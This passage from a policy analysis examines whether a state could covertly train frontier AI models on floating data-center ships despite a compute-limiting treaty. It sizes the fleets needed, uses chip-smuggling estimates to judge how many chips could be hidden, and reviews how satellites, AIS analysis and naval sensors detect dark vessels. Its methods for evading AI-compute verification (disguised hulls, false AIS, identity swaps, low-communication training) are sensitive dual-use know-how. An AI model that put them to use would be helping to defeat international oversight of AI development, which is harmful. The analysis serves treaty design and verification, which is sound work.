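| Limit in the MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 334 | 0.3 MW | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 H100e | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 85 MW | 2 | 1 | 57 |
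| Grok 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 134,000 | 114 MW | 3 | 1 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | 334,000 | 284 MW | 6 | 2 | 190 |
| All of Colossus 2 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 million | 946 MW | 19 | 5 | 631 |
| Epoch AI's projection for late 2027 | 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 million | 2,125 MW | 43 | 11 | 1,417 |

Cooling and power equipment add little to the number of hulls, because each hull carries its own. At a PUE of 1.1, the six hulls in the GPT-6 Astra row would need 312 MW of electricity and pump about 16 tonnes of seawater a second through their heat exchangers. On land, that equipment comes in separate modules, so a container site for the same run would have about 570 units, including generators. Nobody could move such a site quickly or disguise it as a freight yard.

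A fleet of six hulls would still be three times the size of Samsung's Texas project. The 200 MW hulls exist only as a design.

### What would change the answer

The next table takes the run the size of GPT-6 Astra's and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | IT power | 50 MW hulls |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 284 MW | 6 |
| Amazon's chips, at 1.27 kW per H100e | 424 MW | 9 |
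| Berg and Ho's speed | 124 MW | 3 |
| A year of training instead of 100 days | 78 MW | 2 |
| Chips from two years later | 145 MW | 3 |
| Training methods three times as efficient | 95 MW | 2 |
| Hulls joined only by slow links | 432 MW | 9 |

Time is the easiest of these for a cheater to change. A company racing its competitors can't spend a year on one run, but an agreement that worked would hold the competitors back, so a cheater could take longer. A single 50 MW hull could do all the computing for a GPT-6 Astra in about 19 months, though it would have to stay hidden the whole time.

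The row for newer chips uses Berg and Ho's assumption that hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. A cheater would benefit from these gains only if it could get the new chips. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor chip factories and track new chips to declared data centers, so a hidden fleet would probably have to keep the hardware it started with.

Better training methods are harder to control because they are information. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that models that now need a city-sized data center may later need only a university laboratory's hardware. The threefold gain in the table is an illustration, not a forecast. Another threefold gain would cut the power needed to 32 MW, and the training run would then fit in one hull or 22 computing containers.

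Nobody knows how fast such gains would come under a treaty that restricted research. MIRI wants to restrict it, but acknowledges early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing capacity than 16 H100s to develop and test. A ban on unregistered clusters above that size would do little to stop that work. But some methods show their benefit only in large runs, and a cheater would have to use some of its hidden chips to find out which ones do.

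Prices are a rough indicator of how fast the computing needed for a given result can fall. The cost of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the cost of any other transformative technology in history, according to Epoch AI research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This price is for using models, not training them, and cheaper chips account for part of the drop.

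### Using a model that already exists

A state may not need to train a new model, because it could run or refine one that it already has or that a company has released.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 16 H100s. A 50 MW hull could hold about 42,000 actual H100s, enough for some 2,600 copies. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and writing text uses chips less efficiently than training does. If the chips reached 10% of their peak speed, the hull would produce about 2 million tokens a second, enough to work on 40,000 tasks at once at 50 tokens a second each. A model that used only a tenth of its parameters for each token might manage several times as many.

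The size needed for refining a model depends on how much further training the state wants. If it used a tenth of the computing that went into GPT-6 Astra, it would need 33,000 H100e for 100 days. That would take 28 MW, or about half of one hull.

One hull can therefore be a serious violation even if the state never trains a frontier model on it. Slow links and broken servers would also matter much less for other uses than they do for training.

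### What breakdowns cost

Large training runs stop often. At the interruption rate per GPU that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, which is still the most useful public figure, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop every half hour, and a run on 334,000 would stop every nine minutes.

After each stop, the operator goes back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeats the work done since then. The share of time lost is roughly

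Time lost = (restart time + half the time between checkpoints) ÷ time between interruptions

If a restart takes five minutes and the system saves a checkpoint every five minutes, each interruption loses 7.5 minutes on average. A 50 MW hull full of H100s would be interrupted every 73 minutes and lose about 10% of its time. But if any single fault halted all 334,000 chips, the run would lose more than 80% of its time.

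Companies already train on very large clusters, so they have presumably found ways to fail less often or recover faster. Newer chips also help, because each does the work of several H100s, so the same computing needs fewer parts that can break. With low-communication training, a fault in one hull doesn't have to stop the others. Every hull still loses its 10%, but the loss doesn't grow with the size of the fleet. This gives a cheater a good reason to use such methods even between barges connected by fast fiber.

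Repairs are the bigger problem far from port. At Meta's rate, a 50 MW hull with 42,000 H100s would have about 20 interruptions a day. Some would need only a restart, but others would need a technician. The table shows the average share of computing capacity a hull would lose if each fault needing a technician disabled one eight-chip server until the next repair visit.

| Time between repair visits | Every interruption needs a technician | One in four does |
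|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| 100 days | 17% | 4.6% |
| A year | 46% | 15% |

The first column is a worst case. The one-in-four figure is an assumption, because Meta's record comes from a building where technicians were always close by. The figure also leaves out any faults that vibration, salt or damp would add.

A state could probably complete a 100-day run without repairs if it accepted the losses from failed hardware. In the worst case, it would need 11 hulls with slow links instead of nine to match GPT-6 Astra, and they would burn almost three LNG carriers' cargoes if they ran on gas. For a year-long run, it would be much better to have technicians and spare parts on board. A small crew could manage five repairs a day and might even manage 20, since many repairs consist of cleaning or reseating an optical connection.

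### Could a state get the chips?

At the 2025 price of an H100, the chips for the GPT-6 Astra run would cost about $10 billion, which a large state could pay. It would be harder to acquire 334,000 H100e without another state finding out, or to hold back that many while other states are counting chips.

A MIRI researcher has published a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under MIRI's own draft agreement, but says that nobody knows the number. Owners might hide chips before the agreement began, or pool gaming chips and modify them for AI. The guess covers all the chips that monitors would miss, so a single secret project might hold only part of the total. If it held them all, they would fill between a sixth of a 50 MW hull and eight and a half such hulls.

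*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, and depends on an agreement between the United States and China. In the supplement on covert projects, the group considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement. Assuming that the American side also does its job well, the group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

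Because the estimate is a percentage of the world's computing capacity, the number of hidden chips depends on when the agreement starts. At the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100e, so the range would have been 22,000 to 310,000. Even the top of that range would not have been quite enough to complete the GPT-6 Astra run in 100 days. Capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In the Plan A scenario the world has around 200 million H100e by the start of 2029, and the same percentages give 200,000 to 2.8 million. Delaying an agreement would therefore give a cheater more chips to hide, even if inspectors became no worse at finding them.

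The AI Futures Project doesn't think a hidden stock of this size would let a secret project win the AI race quickly. According to *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The project would move slowly because progress depends on computing power. But Plan A would also require AI research to be public, so a secret project could use any method that others published. The estimate holds only if most progress comes from using more chips, a condition the plan tries to create.

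### What smuggling shows

Both of those figures are about a future agreement. The best evidence of what people have already moved in secret is the smuggling of American AI chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

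Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. The first started with the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. The analysts assumed that about a quarter of the diverted chips had been detected, though they considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave about 530,000 H100e.

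For the second estimate, Epoch AI started from the black market in China. It multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who dealt with no vendor, which gave about 700,000 chips. The two estimates are close, but they are not fully independent because some of the same chips may appear in both. Both also depend on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors missed.

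Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in the allegations. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to around 111,000 H100e, enough to fill almost two 50 MW hulls. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

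Trade records alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $31,000 a chip, that is about 430 H100s. If Epoch AI is right, the whole trade was more than a thousand times larger than the traced shipments.

Grunewald and Fist earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine…* (2025). Their median was 140,000, somewhat lower than Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year. Epoch AI borrowed part of its market model from them, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

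| Source | What it counts | Method | H100e | 50 MW hulls to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Chips that monitors would miss | One researcher's guess | 10,000–500,000 | 1–9 |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert before an agreement, from the 2029 stock | Model of a covert project | 200,000–2.8 million | 4–48 |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Known cases and market reports | 290,000–1.6 million | 5–28 |

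The smuggled chips are not a hidden stock in the sense that matters for an agreement, because China could declare them if it joined. They got past American export controls, but selling them inside China is legal, and the Chinese government may know where many of them are. The smugglers also had to evade only one government's rules, and they had willing buyers and a manufacturer that wanted sales. Under the MIRI draft, both powers would check the factories and the sales records.

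A state that already owns chips could try to leave some out of its declaration, which would be easier than smuggling. If 660,000 H100e was a third of China's capacity at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million, and the GPT-6 Astra run would have taken a sixth of it. China would have had to leave out that sixth, while the United States, with far more chips, would have had to leave out a much smaller share. Inspectors would need to compare each declaration with years of sales records, which are unreliable because they list smuggled chips under the wrong country.

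Chip supply looks like a tighter limit than power or cooling for a fleet the size of Colossus 2, which would need 1.1 million H100e. That is more than twice MIRI's highest figure and well above Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips. It is near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range only because that range is based on the much larger stock assumed for 2029. Two or three hulls would need 118,000 to 176,000 H100e, which is well within MIRI's range and below the low end of Epoch AI's and the AI Futures Project's.

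MIRI expects any hidden stock of chips to shrink as they wear out, though it knows of no good estimate of how long they last. A fleet at sea with no source of new chips would have to take parts from some servers to repair the rest.

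## How dark vessels are detected

Verifiers must be able to find a single ship at sea, because one ship carrying a 50 MW data center could be a serious violation. Such a ship might be about 120 meters long, like the one MOL plans, and radar satellites detect more than 95% of ships over 50 meters in the coastal waters they image. A state hiding a compute ship would therefore have to rely on gaps in satellite coverage and on the difficulty of identifying the ships that satellites detect. Dark vessels, which broadcast no AIS signal or a false one, already benefit from both.

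### What AIS reports and how it fails

AIS broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed by radio every two seconds to three minutes. It is mainly meant to prevent collisions, so anyone with a receiver, including satellite operators, can pick up the signal. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, made it compulsory by the end of 2004. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the rule covers ships of at least 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. Crews must always leave AIS on unless an international agreement or rule protects the ship's navigational information.

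A cheating state could leave AIS off without breaking any shipping rule by putting its compute ship in an exempt category. A flag state may excuse certain ships from the AIS rule, and the treaty chapter that contains the rule, *SOLAS V on safety of navigation*, lets governments decide how far the chapter applies to fishing vessels. The chapter does not normally apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service.

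The crew of an ordinary merchant ship can also switch AIS off. This is suspicious, but crews sometimes do it to avoid pirates. The IMO warns that a gap in transmission does not prove anything illegal, as the pseudonymous blogger Beefeater Fella (2026) notes in *THE SHADOW FLEET*.

A crew can instead leave AIS on and broadcast a false position. On August 27, 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop appeared simultaneously near the Bosporus and on another part of the Turkish coast about 800 kilometers away. Analysts cited in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) think tankers like the Pirop are trying to avoid Ukrainian drones as well as sanctions.

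Two crews can also swap their ships' identities. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Waters* (2026) describes "handshakes", in which a tanker drifts up to a fishing vessel and each then leaves broadcasting the other's identity.

A ship can look dark even when its AIS works properly. Receivers on shore usually pick up signals from only a few tens of kilometers away, and in crowded waters a satellite receives so many messages at once that some are lost. Some governments also restrict the data from receivers on their coasts.

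Large merchant ships on international voyages also have to report their position to their flag state by satellite at least four times a day. Other governments can request those reports if they have a legitimate interest. The reports are useful against private smugglers, but much less so when the flag state itself is cheating.

### Sensors that work without the crew's help

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is the standard way to search for dark vessels. A satellite sends microwave pulses toward the sea and records the echoes. Calm water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite, whereas the sides and corners of a steel hull send much of it back, so a ship appears as a cluster of bright pixels. Waves brighten the background and can hide a small boat, and wood and fiberglass reflect radar poorly. Some commercial radar satellites can show details smaller than a meter, but only over a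 small area at a time, so analysts use them mainly to examine ships they have already found.

Optical satellites cannot work at night or through cloud, but their images are easier for a person to interpret. The European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters, and analysts can work out a moving ship's speed and heading from its wake, according to *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* by Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps activity at sea. The group also uses sharper images from the company Planet, which can reveal boats as short as 5 meters, according to its *Partnering with Planet to bring coastal waters and small vessels into focus*.

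Weather satellites can record lights on the sea at night. This makes squid boats easy to detect, because they use powerful lamps to attract their catch. A merchant ship is much dimmer, and its crew can turn off most of the lights.

Other satellites locate ships by their radio emissions, including those from the radar that crews use for navigation. Several satellites fly in formation and record when the same signal reaches each of them:

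Difference in distance = speed of light × difference in arrival time

If a signal reaches one satellite 10 microseconds before another, the ship is 3 kilometers closer to the first. Each pair of satellites narrows the position to a curve on the sea, and the ship is where two curves cross. The method can also expose a false AIS position, because it locates the transmitter whatever the message contains. It fails if the crew keeps radio silence, which means sailing without radar or satellite links.

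The curve of the Earth limits radar on aircraft and on the coast. The maximum distance is approximately

Distance in kilometers = 4.1 × (√radar height + √ship height), with heights in meters

For a ship standing 25 meters above the water, this gives a range of about 60 kilometers for a radar on a 100-meter cliff and 400 kilometers for an aircraft at 9,000 meters. The aircraft could in principle scan 640,000 square kilometers an hour when flying at 800 kilometers an hour. Its crew would then have to fly much closer to each unknown ship to photograph it or read its name. Coastal radar can also follow small boats that carry no AIS. *Estimating Speed Error of Commercial Radar Tracking* examines how accurately it measures their speed, with the aim of protecting whales from collisions.

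Underwater microphones pick up the sound of engines and propellers. The deep-water sound layer that helps navies track submarines also carries the noise of merchant ships over hundreds of kilometers. A ship drifting with its propeller stopped is quieter, but a compute ship's generators and pumps would still run.

| Sensor | Resolution or accuracy | Coverage | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 radar | about 20 m | Most coastal waters, every 12 days per satellite | Most of the open ocean, small boats |
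| Sentinel-2 optical | 10 m | Mostly coastal, every 5 days | Night, cloud, haze |
| Planet optical | boats of about 5 m | Coastal waters, every 1–3 weeks | Night, cloud, haze |
| Night-light satellites | about 750 m | Worldwide, every night | Dim ships, cloud |
| Radio-locating satellites | typically a few kilometers | Worldwide, often several passes a day | Radio silence |
| Patrol aircraft | good enough to identify a ship | Up to 400 km to each side | Waters far from an air base |
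| Coastal radar | tens of meters | About 60 km, continuous | Anything over the horizon |
| Underwater listening | direction, sometimes position | Around fixed sensors, continuous | Quiet ships, noisy waters |

### From a bright pixel to a dark ship

The most complete public search for dark vessels is by Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*. They analyzed 753,030 Sentinel-1 radar images and 53 billion AIS messages to map activity in coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. Their procedure, now the usual one, has four steps:

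1. A program flags every pixel that is far brighter than the sea around it.
2. A neural network examines each flagged object, rejects false alarms and estimates the object's length.
3. Another program estimates where each ship with AIS was when the satellite took the image, and scores every possible pairing of a ship with a radar detection.
4. The program accepts the best pairings, and any vessel left over counts as "not publicly tracked".

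The test in the first step is

Pixel brightness > average brightness nearby + n × standard deviation nearby

Paolo and colleagues set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, because the background brightness of the images changed over time. In tests of the second step, the neural network distinguished real objects from noise 97.5% of the time, and its length estimates were typically off by 22 meters.

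The third step is the hardest, because a ship's last AIS message may be minutes or hours older than the image. The team used a year of AIS data to map how far, and in which directions, different kinds of ships usually move in a given time. The score for a pairing is

Score = p × L_detect × L_match

Here p is the probability that the ship was where the radar detected something, L_detect is the probability that the radar would have detected a ship of that size, and L_match reflects how well the two lengths agree. Paolo and colleagues estimated that 17 million ships with AIS should have been detectable in the images, so they chose the minimum score that produced 17 million matches. The share of dark vessels therefore depends partly on that estimate.

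On average, about 63,300 vessels were in the study area at any moment. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, compared with 21% to 30% of the transport and energy vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers. The ranges reflect uncertainty about which of the untracked vessels were fishing.

The second range is more relevant to compute ships, but many of the untracked transport and energy vessels were probably broadcasting as usual rather than hiding, because most were in Asian waters with poor satellite reception of AIS. On every other continent, the untracked share was below 20%. Even so, the figures imply that between 7,000 and 11,000 transport and energy vessels were untracked at any moment, so an untracked compute ship near a busy coast would be one of thousands.

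Later studies of protected areas confirm that AIS misses many fishing vessels. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) reports that two-thirds of the fishing vessels detected in coastal reserves between 2022 and 2024 were untracked. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* notes that some were in EU waters, where AIS is mandatory. In strictly protected areas, AIS data missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*.

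### What the coastal map leaves out

The study by Paolo and colleagues covered more than 15% of the ocean, an area that contains over three-quarters of the ocean's industrial activity. It left out most of the open ocean, much of the Arctic and Antarctic, and everything within a kilometer of shore, where the program could misclassify rocks as ships. A barge at a quay would therefore not appear on the map, though analysts could look for it with the methods they use on land.

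A compute ship that stayed at one anchorage for months might also be missing from the vessel data. To avoid counting oil platforms and wind turbines as ships, the team removed objects that repeatedly appeared in the same place, which also removed ships anchored for long periods. The team mapped fixed structures separately by combining six months of images at a time, and counted about 28,000 by the end of 2021. A ship moored for most of a six-month period might appear there as an unexplained structure, so verifiers would need to check both datasets.

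Ships less than a kilometer apart are also harder to detect, because one raises the background brightness that the program compares the other with. This could help hide a compute ship in a crowded anchorage or beside a power ship.

### xView3 and its successors

The US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and Global Fishing Watch ran an international competition in 2021 to improve the detection programs. Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *xView3-SAR*, describe the data: 991 Sentinel-1 images containing 243,018 objects that human labelers, AIS matching or both had identified. More than 2,000 people took part. The organizers scored detection with the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed objects:

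F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of detections that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the program detects.

| Task | Winner's score | Organizers' simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting any object | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Detecting objects within 2 km of shore | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Telling vessels from fixed structures | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Telling fishing vessels from others | 0.84 | 0.39 |

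The winning program's length estimates were off by about 30% on average. These results look much worse than a detection rate above 95%, mainly because most vessels in the data were under 40 meters long and the score also counts false alarms. The program did better on larger vessels. The labels used for scoring were also uncertain, because people sometimes had to guess whether a bright spot was a ship or a rock.

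The fourth-place team came from Skylight, a free monitoring service that now processes radar and optical images from several public satellites. Skylight says it detects more than 1.3 million vessels a month. In 2025, Global Fishing Watch added optical Sentinel-2 images, covered 30% more of the ocean and found about three times as many vessels as in the 2024 study. Much of that gain probably comes from small boats that radar misses, so it matters less for finding a 120-meter hull. The optical images are more useful for checking what a radar detection is.

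Global Fishing Watch's *In landmark year for ocean transparency* reports coverage of 291 million square kilometers in 2025. That is equivalent to about 80% of the world's ocean area, but the figure probably counts the same coastal waters more than once, because the satellites mostly image coasts.

Researchers are now trying to identify ships as well as detect them. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) trains a program to estimate a ship's dimensions and tonnage from radar, so that analysts can compare them with its AIS records. *DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) proposes combining radar, optical images and gaps in AIS tracks into one probability that a vessel is dark. Sharma has tested only that the software works and reports no detection rates from real searches. Global Fishing Watch's *A Research Roadmap* (2026) describes models that identify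 individual ships without an AIS signal, using methods similar to face recognition. If these models work, analysts who had identified a compute ship once could find it again much more easily.

### Why the open ocean is different

Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) provide the best public evidence from the open ocean in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*. They ordered 24 images from the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 of two areas where boats fish for tuna with long lines of hooks. The table compares the detection rates in these areas with those near the coast.

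| Ship length | Coastal waters, Sentinel-1 | Open ocean, RADARSAT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | 60% | 20% |
| 25–50 m | about 80% | 30–70%, by interpolation |
| Over 60 m | over 95% | over 90% |

The lower rates do not show that ships are harder to detect in the open ocean, because they come from different satellites. The difference is small for large ships anyway. All these rates also apply only when a satellite images the water where the ship is, and satellites do this regularly near coasts but seldom far from them.

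Each RADARSAT-2 image covered about 49,000 square kilometers, so covering the whole ocean once would take around 7,300 images. Kroodsma and colleagues calculated that 70 images a week could monitor half the world's longline fishing, because the boats gather in a few areas. A compute ship would have no reason to stay in those areas, and searching the whole ocean at 70 images a week would take two years. Processing the images would be easier. The winning xView3 program needed 13 minutes per image on one chip, so 66 chips could process 7,300 images in a day.

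A search becomes practical if the verifier knows where the ship was recently. The area to search grows with the square of the time since then:

Search area = π × (speed × time)²

A ship sailing at 10 knots could be anywhere in a circle of 620,000 square kilometers after one day. Searching that area would take 13 RADARSAT-2 images, or in principle about an hour of radar scanning by a patrol aircraft. After six days, the circle would be 36 times as large, and searching it would take over 450 images. Losing track of a ship is therefore a small problem for the first day but becomes a serious one within a week.

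A dark ship far from land also has fewer others around it. Kroodsma and colleagues detected 493 vessels and could not match 102 of them to AIS. They estimated that 32% to 40% of the fishing vessels in their Indian Ocean study area were not broadcasting, compared with 10% to 12% in the Pacific. Almost all the dark vessels in the Indian Ocean were probably under 60 meters long. A 120-meter ship with no AIS signal would have stood out there, but it would be much less unusual near a busy Asian coast.

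False alarms would still take up analysts' time. Paolo and colleagues found up to 5.4 false detections per 10,000 square kilometers in quiet waters, though many of these may have been real boats. At that density, the one-day circle would contain up to 335 false detections. Analysts could set aside any that were clearly too short to be the ship they were looking for.

### What the sanctioned-oil tankers show

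Tankers that carry oil despite sanctions are the best existing test of whether large ships can evade detection. Iran and Venezuela have long used such tankers, and Russia built up its own fleet after Western countries restricted its oil exports in December 2022. People usually call these tankers the shadow fleet, though the term has no fixed legal meaning.

Estimates of the fleet's size differ because they cover different sets of vessels. The EU puts Russia's fleet at 600 vessels, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's 'Shadow Fleet' Grows to 600 Vessels, EU Reports* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1,000 tankers worldwide, or 15% to 20% of all tankers. FleetLeaks' *Sanctioned & Suspect Vessels* tracks 958 vessels that at least one of six jurisdictions has sanctioned over Russia. A Ukrainian government database, War & Sanctions' *Marine vessels*, lists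 1,488 vessels, including many that are not tankers.

These long lists show that analysts can identify large ships despite false AIS data. The Pirop was discovered because it appeared to be in two places at once. A handshake can deceive someone who relies on AIS alone, but one satellite image could expose the swap. A typical large tanker is about 250 meters long and a fishing vessel perhaps 30, and that difference is ten times the typical error of a radar length estimate. The tankers' routes help even more, because the ships load at known terminals, pass through narrow straits and unload at ports. This gives analysts many chances to photograph them and correct earlier mistakes.

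The lists do not provide a detection rate, because they leave out any tanker that nobody has noticed. With oil, analysts can at least compare the amount that leaves Russia with the amount that buyers receive, and a large gap would suggest that ships are missing from the lists. Russia's seaborne exports were about 5.4 million barrels a day, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). A compute ship delivers no cargo for analysts to count, and it could avoid ports and straits for months.

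Finding the tankers has not stopped them. In September 2026, tankers already under sanctions carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). That month, 50 Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivered 36% of the fleet's oil. If the other tankers each carried similar amounts, about 140 made deliveries in total. More must have been in service, since some were still on their way or returning empty. FleetLeaks' *US Shadow Fleet Sanctions Efficacy Fades Under Current Administration* (2026) attributes the weakening effect of American sanctions to a lack of enforcement.

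Many owners have also stopped hiding their ships' nationality. The number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 120 to 48 in about a year. In mid-June 2026, the British Navy seized the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel on suspicion of sailing under a false Cameroonian flag. The maritime analysis company Windward then went two months without finding a falsely flagged tanker loading Russian oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) reports that Lloyd's List counted 86 shadow-fleet ships joining the Russian register between the start of July and early October. Most of the tankers that had joined earlier were already under sanctions, according to The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers* (2026).

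The Russian flag makes these tankers easier to identify but harder for other states to board lawfully, and Russian warships have begun to escort some of them. A state with a compute ship might likewise put it under its own flag once rivals had found it.

### What the public can find and what navies can find

Civil organizations publish a lot of data, but often too late to follow a moving ship. The public dataset *Vessel detections from Sentinel 2* (2026) ends 14 days before the present, by which time a ship sailing at 10 knots could be more than 6,000 kilometers away. Skylight's public map is not real-time either. Public data can also stop without warning. Global Fishing Watch's *Missing Sentinel 2 data that feeds vessel detections* (2025) reports that a fault at a data provider interrupted the organization's optical detections in August and September 2025.

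Navies have better ways to follow a ship continuously, but they rarely disclose how well these work. The United States has used groups of satellites to locate ships by their radio and radar signals since 1976. China's optical satellite Gaofen-4 has held a fixed position above the equator since 2015, so it can photograph the same region repeatedly during the day. Each pixel covers about 50 meters, so a 120-meter hull would be two or three pixels long. Several countries also have radars that bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect objects far beyond the horizon. Navies can combine these with patrol aircraft, submarines and seabed microphones, and they can choose which ship to follow.

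No public record shows how often these systems would find one uncooperative merchant ship in the open ocean. Navies built many of them to follow warships, which emit strong radar signals and often travel in groups. A lone, silent ship gives the systems less to detect. But a major navy that already suspected a ship could assign an aircraft or submarine to follow it from port, and would not have to search the ocean for it.

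A government may be reluctant to present such evidence to a treaty body, because doing so could reveal what its sensors can do. It could instead use the secret information to direct a commercial satellite to the right place and show the other parties the resulting image.

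## Telling a compute ship from other ships

Radar satellites can record a ship's size and position, and optical satellites can show the layout of its deck, but neither can detect servers inside the hull. Because a ship large enough for tens of megawatts of computing is easy to detect near a coast, a cheating state would do better to disguise it as another kind of ship than to try to hide it. Verifiers would have to judge what the ship carries from how its owner builds, supplies and uses it.

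### The signature of a compute ship

A ship with 50 MW of computers and its own engines would leave several kinds of evidence, but other ships leave each kind too.

| Clue | A 50 MW compute ship | Ships that can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Yard work | 3 to 8 large engines, big seawater intakes | Cruise ships, power ships |
| Deliveries | More than 5,000 AI servers | None, but crates hide the contents |
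| Movement | Months in one place | Idle ships, tankers storing oil |
| Fuel | About 220 tonnes of diesel a day at rest | Floating oil and gas plants |
| Heat | 28 MW from the funnels, 80 MW into the sea | Power ships, cruise ships |
| Crew | Technicians for up to 20 faults a day | Offshore and research vessels |
| Communications | Silence, or about 2 terabytes of uploads a day | Cruise ships, ships avoiding pirates |

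These clues are much rarer in combination than individually. Very few ships leave a shipyard with new engines, burn as much fuel as a fast container ship and then stay in one place. But a verifier would seldom see every clue, and which ones remain depends on how the state disguises the ship. The ratings below are judgments about how much each clue would help someone who had already found the ship.

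| Clue | Dark ship on the high seas | Ship posing as a tanker or factory vessel | Barge in the state's own port | Naval vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard work | some | some | some | weak |
| Deliveries of chips and generators | some | some | some | weak |
| Long stationary periods | strong | some | none | weak |
| Fuel for the distance sailed | strong | weak | none | weak |
| Heat without movement | some | weak | weak | weak |
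| Crew changes | some | weak | none | none |
| Communications | some | some | none | none |

### A dark ship on the high seas

A dark ship that stays far from land is suspicious once someone finds it, because a merchant ship loses money by staying there. The crew can keep radio silence, and a large enough ship could carry months of fuel. But food, spare parts and replacement technicians have to come from other vessels, and analysts look for ships meeting at sea.

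Analysts have tracked evasive tankers partly by watching for their meetings with other ships. *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, from the American research institute CSIS, describes a tanker that had more than 379 suspicious meetings off Iran and stopped broadcasting its position at least 17 times in Iranian waters. Analysts still recognized it when it reappeared near the Azores with a new name and radio identity. A compute ship might need only a handful of meetings a year, which would give analysts far fewer chances to detect it.

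### A ship that poses as a tanker or factory vessel

A ship that broadcasts its position avoids the suspicion that going silent would raise, but its size has to fit the trade it claims to be in. Equasis' *The 2022 World Merchant Fleet*, a statistical report from a ship-safety database, counts 5,118 oil and chemical tankers with a gross tonnage of at least 25,000 but only five fishing vessels that large. A compute ship disguised as a giant fish-processing ship would therefore attract attention.

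Disguising a compute ship as a tanker is a good way to hide its fuel deliveries, because tankers take on oil as cargo and the ship could burn some of it. Imitating a working tanker is harder, because it sails between terminals and sits lower in the water when full. A compute ship that stayed at anchor for months could pass for floating oil storage, but storage tankers do not produce tens of megawatts of heat.

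A floating oil production plant has nearly all the signs of a compute ship, including large generators, hot exhaust, a big crew and years spent in one place. But the plant sits above an oil field and tankers collect its oil, so analysts could check for both.

False papers can support either disguise. Each ship has an IMO number that is meant to be permanent. The number must be visible on the hull, but owners sometimes paint over it, according to The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*. The number that identifies a ship's radio can change when the ship changes owners. Lloyd's List describes the Macho Queen, a sanctioned supertanker that took a scrapped ship's IMO number and the radio number of a ship still in service. A fraudster can also get a new IMO number for a ship that does not exist, which C4ADS's *Unmasked* (2021) calls a fabricated identity.

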